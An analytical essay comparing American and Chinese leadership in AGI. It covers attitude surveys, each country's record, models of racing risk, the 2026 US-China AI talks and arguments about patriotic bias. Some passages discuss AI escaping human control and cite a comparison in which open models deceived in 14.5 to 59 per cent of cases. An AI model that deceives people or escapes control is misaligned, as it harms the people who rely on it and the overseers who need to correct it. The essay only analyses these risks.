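In February 2026 David Althaus replied to Wei Dai with results from a survey that he and his colleagues had run in several countries on attitudes to extreme punishment. They asked, for example, whether respondents would create a system that made people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and whether we should create hell if it didn't exist. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements, compared with about 10 to 14 per cent of Americans, although most Chinese people are atheists or agnostics.

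Wei Dai didn't believe it. He had found a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58 per cent of all people deserved eternal unbearable pain, and he suspected that many of them had answered at random. Althaus explained that the table included nearly all of the 2,980 participants. For the main results, the researchers had removed people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or contradicted themselves. Among the 1,084 who remained, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 10 per cent of people deserved such pain.

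Wei Dai replied that if so many more Chinese participants had been careless, the ones who remained might be less reliable too. Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, answered that random clicking was unlikely to produce the headline figures. To be counted in those figures, a respondent had to agree with the question about hell, choose "forever" from eleven possible durations, and say that at least 1 per cent of people deserved it. The share who met all three conditions stayed about the same even without attention checks.

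Her answer about random clicking is fairly convincing. Someone who answers at random will choose "forever" about one time in eleven, so they will meet all three conditions less than 9 per cent of the time. Adding such people to the Chinese sample would lower a figure of 16 per cent. But other kinds of carelessness could raise it, such as agreeing with whatever the survey says or always picking the last option, and these habits may be more common in some countries than in others.

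The samples are also small. If about 200 of the 1,084 respondents came from each country, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance. So the survey gives some reason to doubt that cruelty of this kind is a specifically Western danger, but very little reason to think it's a specifically Chinese one. In both countries, more than about 10 per cent of ordinary people seem to endorse something horrifying. Public opinion also matters most where the public has power, so we can infer little about what the Politburo would do from the answers of Chinese respondents.

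### How each country treats people who can't resist it

Some of the strongest objections to an American victory came from people whose countries had been affected by American power. An Indonesian participant in the effective altruists' debate cited the massacres of 1965–66, when the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people they accused of being communists. The United States supported the army and then the dictatorship of General Suharto. Others mentioned the American role in overthrowing elected leaders in Iran, Guatemala and Congo. An Australian, whose country depends on both the United States and China, was so frightened by the prospect of either ruling permanently that he preferred to risk AI that nobody controlled.

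The best-known charge against China concerns its treatment of people inside its borders. Freedom House says that the authorities in Xinjiang have interned more than a million Uyghurs and members of other Turkic minorities. The authorities have also coerced women into sterilisation, sent hundreds of thousands of people to low-wage jobs far from home, and put children in boarding schools that teach only in Mandarin. The Chinese government says that the internment centres were voluntary schools that prevented terrorism. Leaked internal documents describe armed guards with orders to shoot anyone who tried to escape.

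Whether a foreigner should give more weight to a country's record abroad or at home depends on how much power winning would bring. If the winner is only ahead of other countries, its past treatment of them is the better guide, and America's record of coups and invasions counts heavily against it. But if the winner gains control over everyone, it will govern people who were once foreigners. The better guide is then how it treats groups at home that it distrusts and that can't vote it out, and China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang counts heavily against it. American history includes slavery and the destruction of native peoples, but the American government does nothing comparable to its citizens now.

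China's record abroad is also hard to interpret. It hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but for most of that time it couldn't have invaded a distant country, while the United States had the strongest armed forces in the world. The United States has used a large advantage in power both to invade Iraq and to rebuild Germany and Japan. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it used two of them on Japanese cities but didn't use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. Nobody has seen what the CCP would do with a similar advantage.

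Two participants disagreed about whether a government's intentions matter in this comparison. One thought the Great Leap Forward was a poor guide to the future because the leaders behind it meant well, whereas American policy in Latin America was cynical. The other replied that a government that causes great harm by accident is likely to do so again, and that the victims won't care why. I think the second is closer to the truth about AGI, because a well-meaning blunder could be permanent.

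#### What people in other countries think

Most of the world's people are neither American nor Chinese, and pollsters have asked some of them about both countries. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) covers about three dozen countries. People viewed China more positively than the United States in 25 of them, and more people had confidence in Xi than in Donald Trump in 22. The United States came out ahead in only six, according to Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026). A Gallup poll also found that more people worldwide disapprove than approve of each country.

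These are large surveys (Pew's had 42,151 respondents), but nobody asked respondents who should control AGI. Many were probably reacting to the news. The United States and Israel launched military strikes on Iran while Pew was conducting its interviews, between February and May 2026. When Joe Biden was president, people had more confidence in him than in Xi. Opinions that change this much with one election are better evidence about a president than about a country, though the president may matter more than the country if AGI arrives during his term.

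Four of the six countries in the survey that prefer the United States are India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. All four are close to China, and the first three have territorial disputes with it. In Canada, favourable views of the United States fell from 57 per cent in 2023 to 33 per cent in 2026. People seem to be warier of whichever power is near enough to coerce them. AGI could let the winner coerce distant countries too, so the views of people who already live near one of the two powers may be the most informative, but those near China tend to be warier of China, and Canadians have grown warier of the United States.

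### Which country would keep control of its AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that America needs a healthy lead partly for safety, because a laboratory whose rival is two years behind, rather than two months, has time to stop and fix a dangerous problem. OscarD agrees, and adds that since the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both sides rushing. He admits that America might not use a large lead to slow down.

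He also thinks that more people in the West understand the risk of AI escaping human control. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* made the same case in 2025. The commenter asked where to find Chinese equivalents of the British and American government institutes for AI safety, or of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The commenter also asked whether any Chinese laboratory had published a plan for handling more dangerous systems that was as detailed as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and whether anyone had resigned from a Chinese laboratory in protest over safety.

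The answers were somewhat better for China than the questions implied. Another commenter cited a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, as evidence that Chinese researchers discuss these dangers, sometimes including human extinction. Several people in China, including a dean at Tsinghua University, have signed a public statement that AI could cause extinction. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, has said that a Politburo member he met in China took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously. But far more people seem to be working on the problem in the West.

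Published plans are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a company can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Research on controlling AI doesn't guarantee that a laboratory will control its own systems. A laboratory with a hundred safety researchers might still take more risk than one with ten if it builds more powerful systems and gives them more freedom.

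Comparing how often each country's AI has misbehaved isn't straightforward either. In the United States, journalists, outside testers and the companies themselves can make failures public. The CCP controls the media and suppressed early information about COVID-19, so a Chinese laboratory's failures could remain secret. Counting known incidents would penalise the country that was more honest about them. One commenter thinks the difference is small because top laboratories publish little anywhere. They may publish little about their methods, but an alarmed American employee can still go to a newspaper.

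There isn't much evidence that censorship also makes Chinese models worse by training them to deceive, as some people have suggested. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5 per cent, while two of OpenAI's open models deceived in 47 and 59 per cent of cases. Those were the only American models in the comparison, and they weren't OpenAI's best, so the result doesn't show that American models deceive more. But it is evidence against the idea that censorship has already made Chinese models unusually deceptive.

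#### A party that is jealous of its power

The most surprising argument for China draws on remarks by Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese elite. It runs as follows:

1. The CCP cares above all about staying in power.
2. AI that nobody controlled would threaten its power at least as much as a foreign rival would.
3. The party can put officials inside every company and agency that works on AI, and can order any of them to stop.
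4. So it might stop a dangerous project sooner than the American government, which would first have to notice the danger and then overrule a private firm.

On this argument, the less you trust the CCP's motives, the more you can trust it to prevent a rogue AI. There is some evidence that it will accept slower AI progress for the sake of other aims. It has turned down advanced Nvidia chips that the American government was willing to let it buy, apparently because it wants Chinese firms to make their own. American voters are sceptical of AI, but Congress has so far passed little legislation to restrain it.

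The third step of the argument is weak. Officials can stop a project only if somebody tells them that it's going wrong, and people in authoritarian systems often have good reason not to. A safety officer who halts the national AI project on a suspicion will make powerful enemies, but will probably be fine if he keeps quiet, at least until it's too late. Authoritarian systems have suppressed such information before. Local officials inflated harvest reports during the Great Leap Forward, and the operators of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl hadn't been told about a dangerous flaw in its design. A Chinese engineer could still report a problem privately to the party, but she would have nowhere else to go if the official she told ignored her.

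The first step also supports the opposite conclusion. A party that cares most about power will want AI for surveillance and for its army, and it will fear falling behind the United States. It might therefore take risks that a more relaxed government would avoid. Refusing foreign chips shows that the party has priorities besides speed, but not that it would stop for safety. So Shih's point is a good reason not to assume that China would be reckless, but it doesn't show that China would be more careful.

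#### Combining the two questions

We can now put the two questions together with some invented numbers. Suppose that a future in which humanity loses control of AI is worth 0, and that a future in which Americans control it is worth 100. Let *c* be the value of a future in which the CCP controls it, *p* the chance that an American-led project keeps control, and *q* the chance that a Chinese-led project does. A Chinese lead is then better if

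*q* × *c* > *p* × 100

If *p* is 60 per cent, the chance *q* that China would need is:

| Value of a future under the CCP (*c*) | Chance of keeping control above which a Chinese lead is better |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 90 | 67% |
| 75 | 80% |
| 50 | impossible (120%) |

OscarD expects a Chinese-led future to miss most of what a better one could achieve, so his *c* is well below 50 and no amount of Chinese caution could change his mind. Someone who cares mainly about ordinary welfare might set *c* at 90, so Shih's argument would only have to be worth about seven percentage points. Someone who thinks a president with AGI would soon rule alone might see little difference between the two governments, so her judgment would depend almost entirely on which country is more careful.

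The evidence on power and dissent is the clearest, and it supports a *c* below 100. Neither country has a convincing advantage on living standards, sharing or the treatment of foreigners. America has more people working on keeping control of AI and more ways for bad news to get out, while China's government could step in faster if it wanted to. I don't see enough in those differences to make *q* much higher than *p*. A modest preference for an American lead therefore seems reasonable, even for someone in Jakarta or Lima. But that preference should shrink whenever American courts, elections or newspapers get weaker, and anyone whose preference never shrinks when this happens should question what it was based on.

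## Setting the choice of winner against the cost of the race

Someone with a modest preference for an American lead still doesn't know whether America should race. Racing makes an American lead more likely, but it may also raise the risk that the winner loses control of its AI or that the two countries go to war.

Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, sets out what an American has to believe before the preference turns into a reason to race:

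1. Somebody could build AI that lets one country dominate the others.
2. It would be good for the United States to be that country.
3. The United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing is still its best option after other countries have reacted.

Comparing the two countries helps only to assess the claim that American dominance would be good. People often treat the rest of the argument as background, although other countries' reactions could easily decide whether it holds. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If the Chinese government wasn't doing so, an American programme might have given it a reason to start.

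### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose that a future in which one's own country leads and keeps control of its AI is worth 1, a future in which the rival does so is worth *v*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *q* now stand for the chance that one's own country leads, and *r* for the chance of catastrophe. The expected value of a policy is

(1 − *r*) × (*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*)

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is how good the future will be on average if we avoid it.

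With some invented numbers, racing gives *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.2, while a more cautious policy gives *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1. Then:

- Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.64 + 0.16*v*.
- Caution is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.45 + 0.45*v*.

Out of a hundred futures, racing replaces 29 in which the rival succeeds safely with 19 in which one's own country does and 10 catastrophes. Racing is therefore better only if 0.19 is more than 0.29*v*, so *v* must be below about 0.66.

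| Value of the rival's safe success (*v*) | Racing | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

If the right value for *v* is 0.8 but loyalty lowers someone's estimate to 0.5, she'll choose racing when she should have chosen caution. She can make this mistake even if she gets every other number right and doesn't think the rival is monstrous. She only has to think its success would be half as good as her own country's.

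The decision is just as sensitive to the risk. If racing raised *r* to 0.3 instead of 0.2, racing would be better only when *v* was below about 0.35. If it raised *r* only to 0.15, the threshold would be 0.82. If racing made catastrophe more than about 44 per cent likely, caution would be better even if the rival's success were worth nothing. People who seem to disagree about the Chinese government may therefore disagree instead about how hard it is to control AI.

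### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

The formula treats the risk as a fixed number, but the risk partly depends on how much each side dreads the other's success. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

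Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. So enmity is 1 − *v*. When it is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. An official who has calmly concluded that the other side would misuse AI has enmity in this sense even if she hates no one, and it affects her decisions in the same way hatred would.

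Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Taking a win from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

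The table applies the model's formulas to two teams with *μ* = 0.5.

| Value of the rival's success (*v*) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0% | 42% |

Low opinions of the rival can therefore make racing look better to each side. When both sides act on those opinions, the race becomes more dangerous for everyone, including people in countries that aren't racing.

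Knowing who is ahead also adds to the danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This complicates the remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest, which include building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Sharing discoveries shows each side how far along the other is. Secrecy prevents this but makes agreements harder to reach.

We shouldn't take the percentages literally, because the teams in the model can't make agreements and every precaution slows them down, whereas some real safety work also makes AI more useful. But the model is still a good reason to expect more enmity to increase the risk.

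### A calculation that favoured racing

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, estimated the value of several policies by simulation and was surprised to find that racing beat not racing. These were the average inputs, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the safe success of an international project is worth 1:

| Who builds the AI | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Expected value |
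|---|---|---|---|
| The US, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, after the US stops | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international project | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

Racing came out at about 0.75, a mixture of the first two rows, and not racing at 0.72. niplav then supposed that the United States would stop racing and campaign for an international project instead. Racing was still very slightly better if the campaign had a 10 per cent chance of success, but at 20 per cent the campaign was better, at 0.77. With these inputs, the two are equal at about 12 or 13 per cent, so a campaign could be worthwhile with a lower chance of success than the 20 per cent in the post's summary.

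The result depends heavily on what "not racing" means. In this model, it means that the United States gives up entirely and China builds the AI alone, which few critics of racing recommend. The United States could instead slow down enough to have only a 40 per cent chance of leading. If this cut the risk from an American-led project to 7.5 per cent, and a Chinese-led project was as careful as if it had no competitor, the policy would be worth about 0.79 with the model's other values, which is better than racing.

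The assumption about how often the United States wins is also doubtful. The first version of the model drew the two countries' finishing dates separately from very wide ranges, so the United States won only about 53 per cent of the races despite being a year ahead on average. If it won five out of six, racing would be worth about 0.82, and the campaign would need about a 38 per cent chance of success to match it.

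The risks matter even more. Commenters objected that the model assumed extra effort would do little to make AI safer, when the main complaint about races is that they reduce that effort. niplav had also chosen figures to suit a typical reader rather than their own beliefs. They personally put the chance of catastrophe at about 60 per cent, mostly from races, and at 45 per cent without a race. With those two figures and everything else unchanged, not racing beats racing by about 0.47 to 0.35, which contradicts the title's claim.

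The model also leaves out how each country responds to the other's offers. One commenter argued that a country can campaign for a treaty while continuing to compete, and that promising to stop regardless would remove China's incentive to agree. This seems right, since offering to stop if the other country does too, with both able to check, is a different policy from stopping alone.

Repeated dealings could help such an offer succeed, because each side can punish cheating later. In Parfit's two-country table, each side does better by holding back if there is at least an even chance of another round and it expects the other to respond to cheating by racing in every later round. But a race to AGI may have a final round, after which the loser can't punish cheating. So it's safer to set up inspections while both sides still think the final round is some way off.

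### Whether anyone should take the gamble

David Manheim, answering ScienceMon's question on the EA Forum, thought that asking who should win was the wrong approach. He compared the race to a game of chicken and said that if he was stuck in one of the cars, he didn't care which side was hitting the accelerator, because uncontrolled superintelligence would kill him whether it came from China or the United States.

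Isaac Dunn read this as a claim that extinction was nearly certain. He replied that if it isn't, it's worth considering who might end up controlling a superintelligence. Manheim said his argument didn't need certainty. Even if the odds were as good as a coin flip, which he considered wildly optimistic, people shouldn't be discussing who should flip the coin, because no one should. Dunn agreed that a coin flip would be unacceptable, and that much smaller risks would be too.

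Suppose *v* is 0.8 and the chance of catastrophe is one half. The formula then gives an expected value of 0.5 if one's own country is certain to lead and 0.4 if the rival is, so Dunn is right that the winner matters. But if the rival were certain to lead and the risk were only 10 per cent, the expected value would be 0.72. With these numbers, an impartial person would much rather see a careful rival win than have her own country lead with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe.

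Manheim's answer also suggests an option the formula leaves out, in which nobody builds AGI yet. We could give that option a value too, counting both the years of ordinary life before AGI and the chance to build it more safely later. If waiting were worth 0.85, it would beat both racing and caution at *v* = 0.8. It would mainly harm people who die in the meantime of diseases that AGI might have cured.

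One country can't choose this option by itself. If its rival will flip the coin regardless, refusing to join in won't prevent the flip, and the country has to face Dunn's question about who would be in control. But joining in may also make the rival hurry, so "they'll do it anyway" is not enough to justify racing.

### Tegmark's case against an alliance

Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI appeals to people who want neither a reckless race nor a Chinese victory. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that it is a mistake whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. His argument is roughly this:

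1. Nobody yet knows how to keep control of AGI.
2. If the alliance races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
3. So whoever finishes first will probably lose control.
4. Losing control would be as bad for the winner as for the loser.

Tegmark calls this race a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He used the same phrase about the commission's proposal to Congress (Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). In terms of the formula, he thinks *r* is so close to 1 that it makes almost no difference who wins.

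If he's right about the risk, his conclusion follows. But many people think the risk is 10 or 20 per cent, and some commenters noted that a person may fear permanent tyranny more than extinction. Someone who thinks a rival's rule would be worse than extinction gives *v* a negative value, and racing can then seem right even at terrible odds. With *v* at −0.5, the invented numbers above give 0.56 for racing and 0.23 for caution. Anyone who gives *v* a negative value should ask whether people already living under the rival government would rather be dead. Most of them clearly wouldn't, although a permanent government with AGI might treat people much worse.

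Tegmark answered that even someone who fears tyranny more would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He proposed that both countries build only AI "tools" that their makers can show are controllable, just as aircraft and drug manufacturers must show that their products are safe. Critics replied that a controllable tool could still help somebody build AGI that nobody controls. His proposal would therefore also need enforcement that both governments trust.

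Effective altruists are divided on this. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a Forum post responding to Tegmark, complains that most of the movement's money and influence supports racing to superintelligence "safely". This is one critic's impression, not a count, but the people it describes need to justify racing as well as their preference for America.

### What winning would achieve

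Racing also looks less attractive if the winner wouldn't dominate anyone. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose the government it wanted. China is much stronger than either opponent. *Against racing to AGI* also doubts that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and adds that racing would make nuclear war more likely.

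When *v* is 0.5, racing looks better if being first always determines the future. Suppose instead that it does so only half the time, and that the future is otherwise worth 0.75 whoever was first. An American lead is then worth 0.875 on average and a Chinese lead 0.625. Racing comes to 0.66 and caution to about 0.68, so caution is slightly better. The race is as dangerous as before, but the difference in value between an American and a Chinese lead has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

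If one side expects the winner to dominate, it has a reason to attack before the other finishes. Mateusz warns that China might launch a pre-emptive strike if it believed America was about to gain that dominance. A country may therefore be in most danger when it seems to be winning, so *q* and *r* can rise together.

### Does a large lead make caution possible?

The best reply to all this is Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead gives the leader time to work on safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When everyone knows how capable each team is, the leader's level of safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is enmity. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are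 equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so if the leader is any safer than this, the second team has reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.8 if enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1. A larger lead lets the leader be safer, but a country that gains its lead by frightening its rival may lose much of that benefit because enmity rises.

America's lead may already be large enough to allow some caution. In 2025, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, a lead of one or two years. The essay put the cost of the safety laws then under discussion, such as requirements to test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers, at about 1 per cent of the cost of training a model, and later proposals at perhaps another 1 per cent. With both, America could train a model about 9.8 times as large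 as China's best, instead of 10 times. By contrast, selling China advanced chips could cut America's advantage in new computing power from 10–30 times to about twice.

Precautions like these, which barely reduce the chance of winning, should be acceptable to almost anyone, including someone who thinks very badly of the Chinese government. If they lowered *q* from 0.80 to 0.79 and *r* from 0.20 to 0.19, they would be an improvement unless *v* was below about 0.01.

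A substantial slowdown would use up more of the lead. A six-month pause would take half of a one-year lead, or a quarter of a two-year lead. A lead over China also doesn't stop American companies from racing each other. If OpenAI is two months ahead of Anthropic, it may not feel able to pause for three months, however far behind China is. So someone who supports racing to gain time for safety should be able to say who will decide to use that time, and what would make them do it.

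### The calls to slow down and the talks of 2026

In September 2026, some of the people building AI said the race was going too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Amodei, who runs the company, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Both companies promised to admit the evaluators, but coordination and international cooperation would do more to slow them down, and those depend on other companies and governments.

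These statements are some evidence that the risk is high, since both men have a lot to gain from moving fast. They aren't conclusive, because a company near the front may also benefit from rules that hold back its competitors.

Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports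 his warning that their interests wouldn't always coincide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI take major military action on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)), and neither government announced a major breakthrough.

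The talks could reduce the risk without changing who leads. If an AI system attacked a Chinese power station by accident, a call from Washington might prevent a war. Shared testing methods might help either country notice a dangerous model before releasing it. Each government would also have a little more reason to trust the other's promises after seeing it keep earlier ones.

But nothing they have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Such restrictions can lengthen America's lead without making its own laboratories hurry, but they also give China a reason to expect hostility. The talks suggest that China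 is willing to discuss the dangers, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accept inspections or a joint project. Neither government has publicly offered the other a deal that would test this.

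## How national loyalty distorts judgments about the world's good

Whether a person prefers racing to caution can depend on how good she thinks it would be for the rival to succeed safely. She has to estimate this from many facts about the two countries, and for each fact she decides whether it is typical, whether there was an excuse and how much it matters. Loyalty can bias each of these judgments slightly, and she may never notice, because each one looks reasonable on its own.

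### Keller's argument that patriots deceive themselves

Keller (2005), in *Patriotism as bad faith*, argues that patriotism by its nature disposes people to misjudge their country. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, runs roughly like this:

1. A patriot believes that her country has real merits, by standards that don't depend on its being hers.
2. But those merits aren't why she is loyal. If a neighbouring country turned out to have more of them, she wouldn't switch. She is loyal to her country because it is hers.
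3. So she has a motive to believe in its merits whether or not the evidence supports them, and she forms beliefs about it differently from beliefs about other countries.
4. She can't admit this motive and remain a patriot, because a belief that she holds for the sake of her loyalty can't justify that loyalty.
5. So she hides from herself where the belief came from.

Jean-Paul Sartre called this kind of self-deception bad faith. Keller concludes that there is a presumptive case for counting patriotism as a vice.

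The first step needs the most defence, because other kinds of love don't seem to require a good opinion of the person loved. A man can love his father while thinking him a bore and a bad businessman. Callan (2011), in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, explains the difference by imagining a son who wrongly believes that his loyalty is justified only if his father is better than other men. The son would be loyal anyway, so he has a strong motive to play down his father's faults. Keller thinks every patriot is in this son's position, except that the patriot isn't making a mistake, because patriotism does involve thinking well of one's country. Someone who called her country completely worthless but herself a devoted patriot would puzzle us.

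Callan illustrates bad faith with Fussell's account of American infantrymen in the Second World War, who typically believed that American tanks were better than anything the Germans could make. Only the brightest and boldest saw that German tanks seriously outgunned American ones, and they then had to explain the fact away. The quality of a tank is about as testable as anything in politics or war, and these men's lives depended on it. A belief about which country would treat humanity better in 2060 gets far less correction.

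### Loyalty without illusions

A patriot could reply that she is loyal to her country because it is her home, whether or not it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this is patriotism, though not an admirable kind, and quotes J. G. Zimmermann's remark that love of country is often "no more than the love of an ass for its stall". This patriot does avoid the problem Keller describes, because she has no flattering belief to protect and can read the worst about her country and stay loyal.

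An effective altruist who wants America to win for everyone's sake can't use this defence, because she needs America to have merits that matter to the world. Keller's first step therefore describes her, even if it is open to dispute as an account of patriots in general. If she is loyal to America, she can't admit it and still claim to be impartial. She may therefore have a stronger motive to deceive herself than a neighbour who flies the flag and makes no claims about humanity.

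Another reply is that patriots love what their country could become. Callan gives the example of Zarah Ghahramani, a student whom the Iranian authorities imprisoned and tortured in Tehran's Evin prison. She consoled herself with the thought that if she survived she would still have Iran. She meant its people, the medieval Persian poets and an ideal of a tolerant country, not the state that had imprisoned her. Callan says the worth of Iranian lives, together with a reasonable hope that Iranians can build just institutions, justifies such love. She doesn't have to believe anything flattering about Iran's past or present, so she has no reason to deceive herself about either.

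Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, doubts that a people can be clearly separated from its state, because many unjust governments have the active support of a large part of their people. Even if any people could build just institutions, that gives little reason to expect them soon. In very hostile circumstances, continuing to hope for them can be a refusal to face facts.

Costa thinks honest patriotism exists but is fragile. The poet Anthony Hecht, who fought in the American infantry, saw machine gunners from his company kill a group of German women and children who were approaching with white flags. His comrades made excuses for the rest of the day. Hecht had been willing to die for his country, but he didn't explain away what he had seen, and he never felt patriotic again.

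Hecht's case also bears on how freely we should accuse people of bad faith. Costa points out that everyone, scientists included, tries to fit new evidence into what they already believe, and this is usually reasonable. It becomes bad faith only when a person would keep doing it almost regardless of the evidence. If we say even Hecht must have been deceiving himself until the massacre, nothing could count against the accusation.

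Keller therefore identifies a motive for self-deception but doesn't show that every patriot gives in to it. The aspirational reply is little help with AGI, though, because an American who loves what her country could become still has to predict what its government will do with AGI in the next few years.

### Countries that speak for humanity

Keller's patriot deceives herself alone. Two writers of the 1930s described how whole countries do it.

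The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that nations are more selfish than the people in them, partly because "the unselfishness of individuals makes for the selfishness of nations". A citizen who gives up comfort or safety for her country is acting unselfishly, so her conscience is clear, and the nation can use her sacrifice for its own interests. But citizens also care about people elsewhere, so a government that wants their support has to present its aims as good for the world. For example, the United States went to war with Spain in 1898 in the name of Cuban freedom, but it came out ruling the Philippines and then fought the Filipinos who wanted independence.

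Ida, the engineer in a national AGI project, could easily make this mistake. If she works eighty hours a week for less than she could earn elsewhere, she is right that she is doing it for other people. But most of them may be her compatriots, and her effort is no evidence of how the project will affect the rest of the world.

Niebuhr's claim is too sweeping if he means that nations never make real sacrifices. Britain worked for decades to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, and many of its sailors died doing so. It's more plausible that such sacrifices are rare enough that we should ask for evidence when someone says a nation is making one.

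The British historian E. H. Carr offered an explanation for why such claims come mostly from the powerful. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he attacked the idea of a natural harmony of interests, which holds that whatever is good for the leading country is good for all. In the nineteenth century, many British writers believed that free trade benefited every nation. Britain had the most advanced factories and could undersell everyone. Germans and Americans who wanted factories of their own tended to prefer tariffs. Carr thought that privileged groups invoke the harmony of interests "in perfect sincerity", so it would be wrong to accuse them of lying.

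People who equate their country's success with the world's good may be partly right. Carr granted that a leading group's prosperity usually brings some benefit to others, and British trade did make many foreigners richer. But when interests diverge, the people who benefit most from an order are badly placed to notice whom it harms.

American claims to lead a liberal international order fit Carr's description quite well. Since 1945 American governments have promoted open trade, alliances and common rules, and West Germany, Japan and South Korea became rich and free under American protection. But the United States also invaded Iraq in 2003 without the authorisation of the UN Security Council, and since 2019 it has kept the World Trade Organization's appeals body from working by blocking appointments to it. Supporters of the order tend to describe such cases as exceptions. Amodei's plan for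 a coalition of democracies to lead in AI and share the benefits has the same structure, since the leader's advantage is supposed to benefit everyone. The plan may be right, but Americans would probably find it convincing even if it were wrong, so its popularity in America is poor evidence for it.

The best-known Chinese counterpart is *tianxia*, "all under heaven". In *The Tianxia System* (2005), the philosopher Zhao Tingyang argued that the world has only international institutions, in which nations bargain for themselves, and none that looks after the world as a whole. He took his model from the Zhou dynasty of about three thousand years ago. The Zhou were a small people who had to govern many larger ones, and on Zhao's account they did it by making membership worth more than rebellion. The system he proposes has no outside, so nobody is a foreigner. An effective altruist might agree with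 much of this, since Zhao asks us to judge from the world's point of view rather than any nation's.

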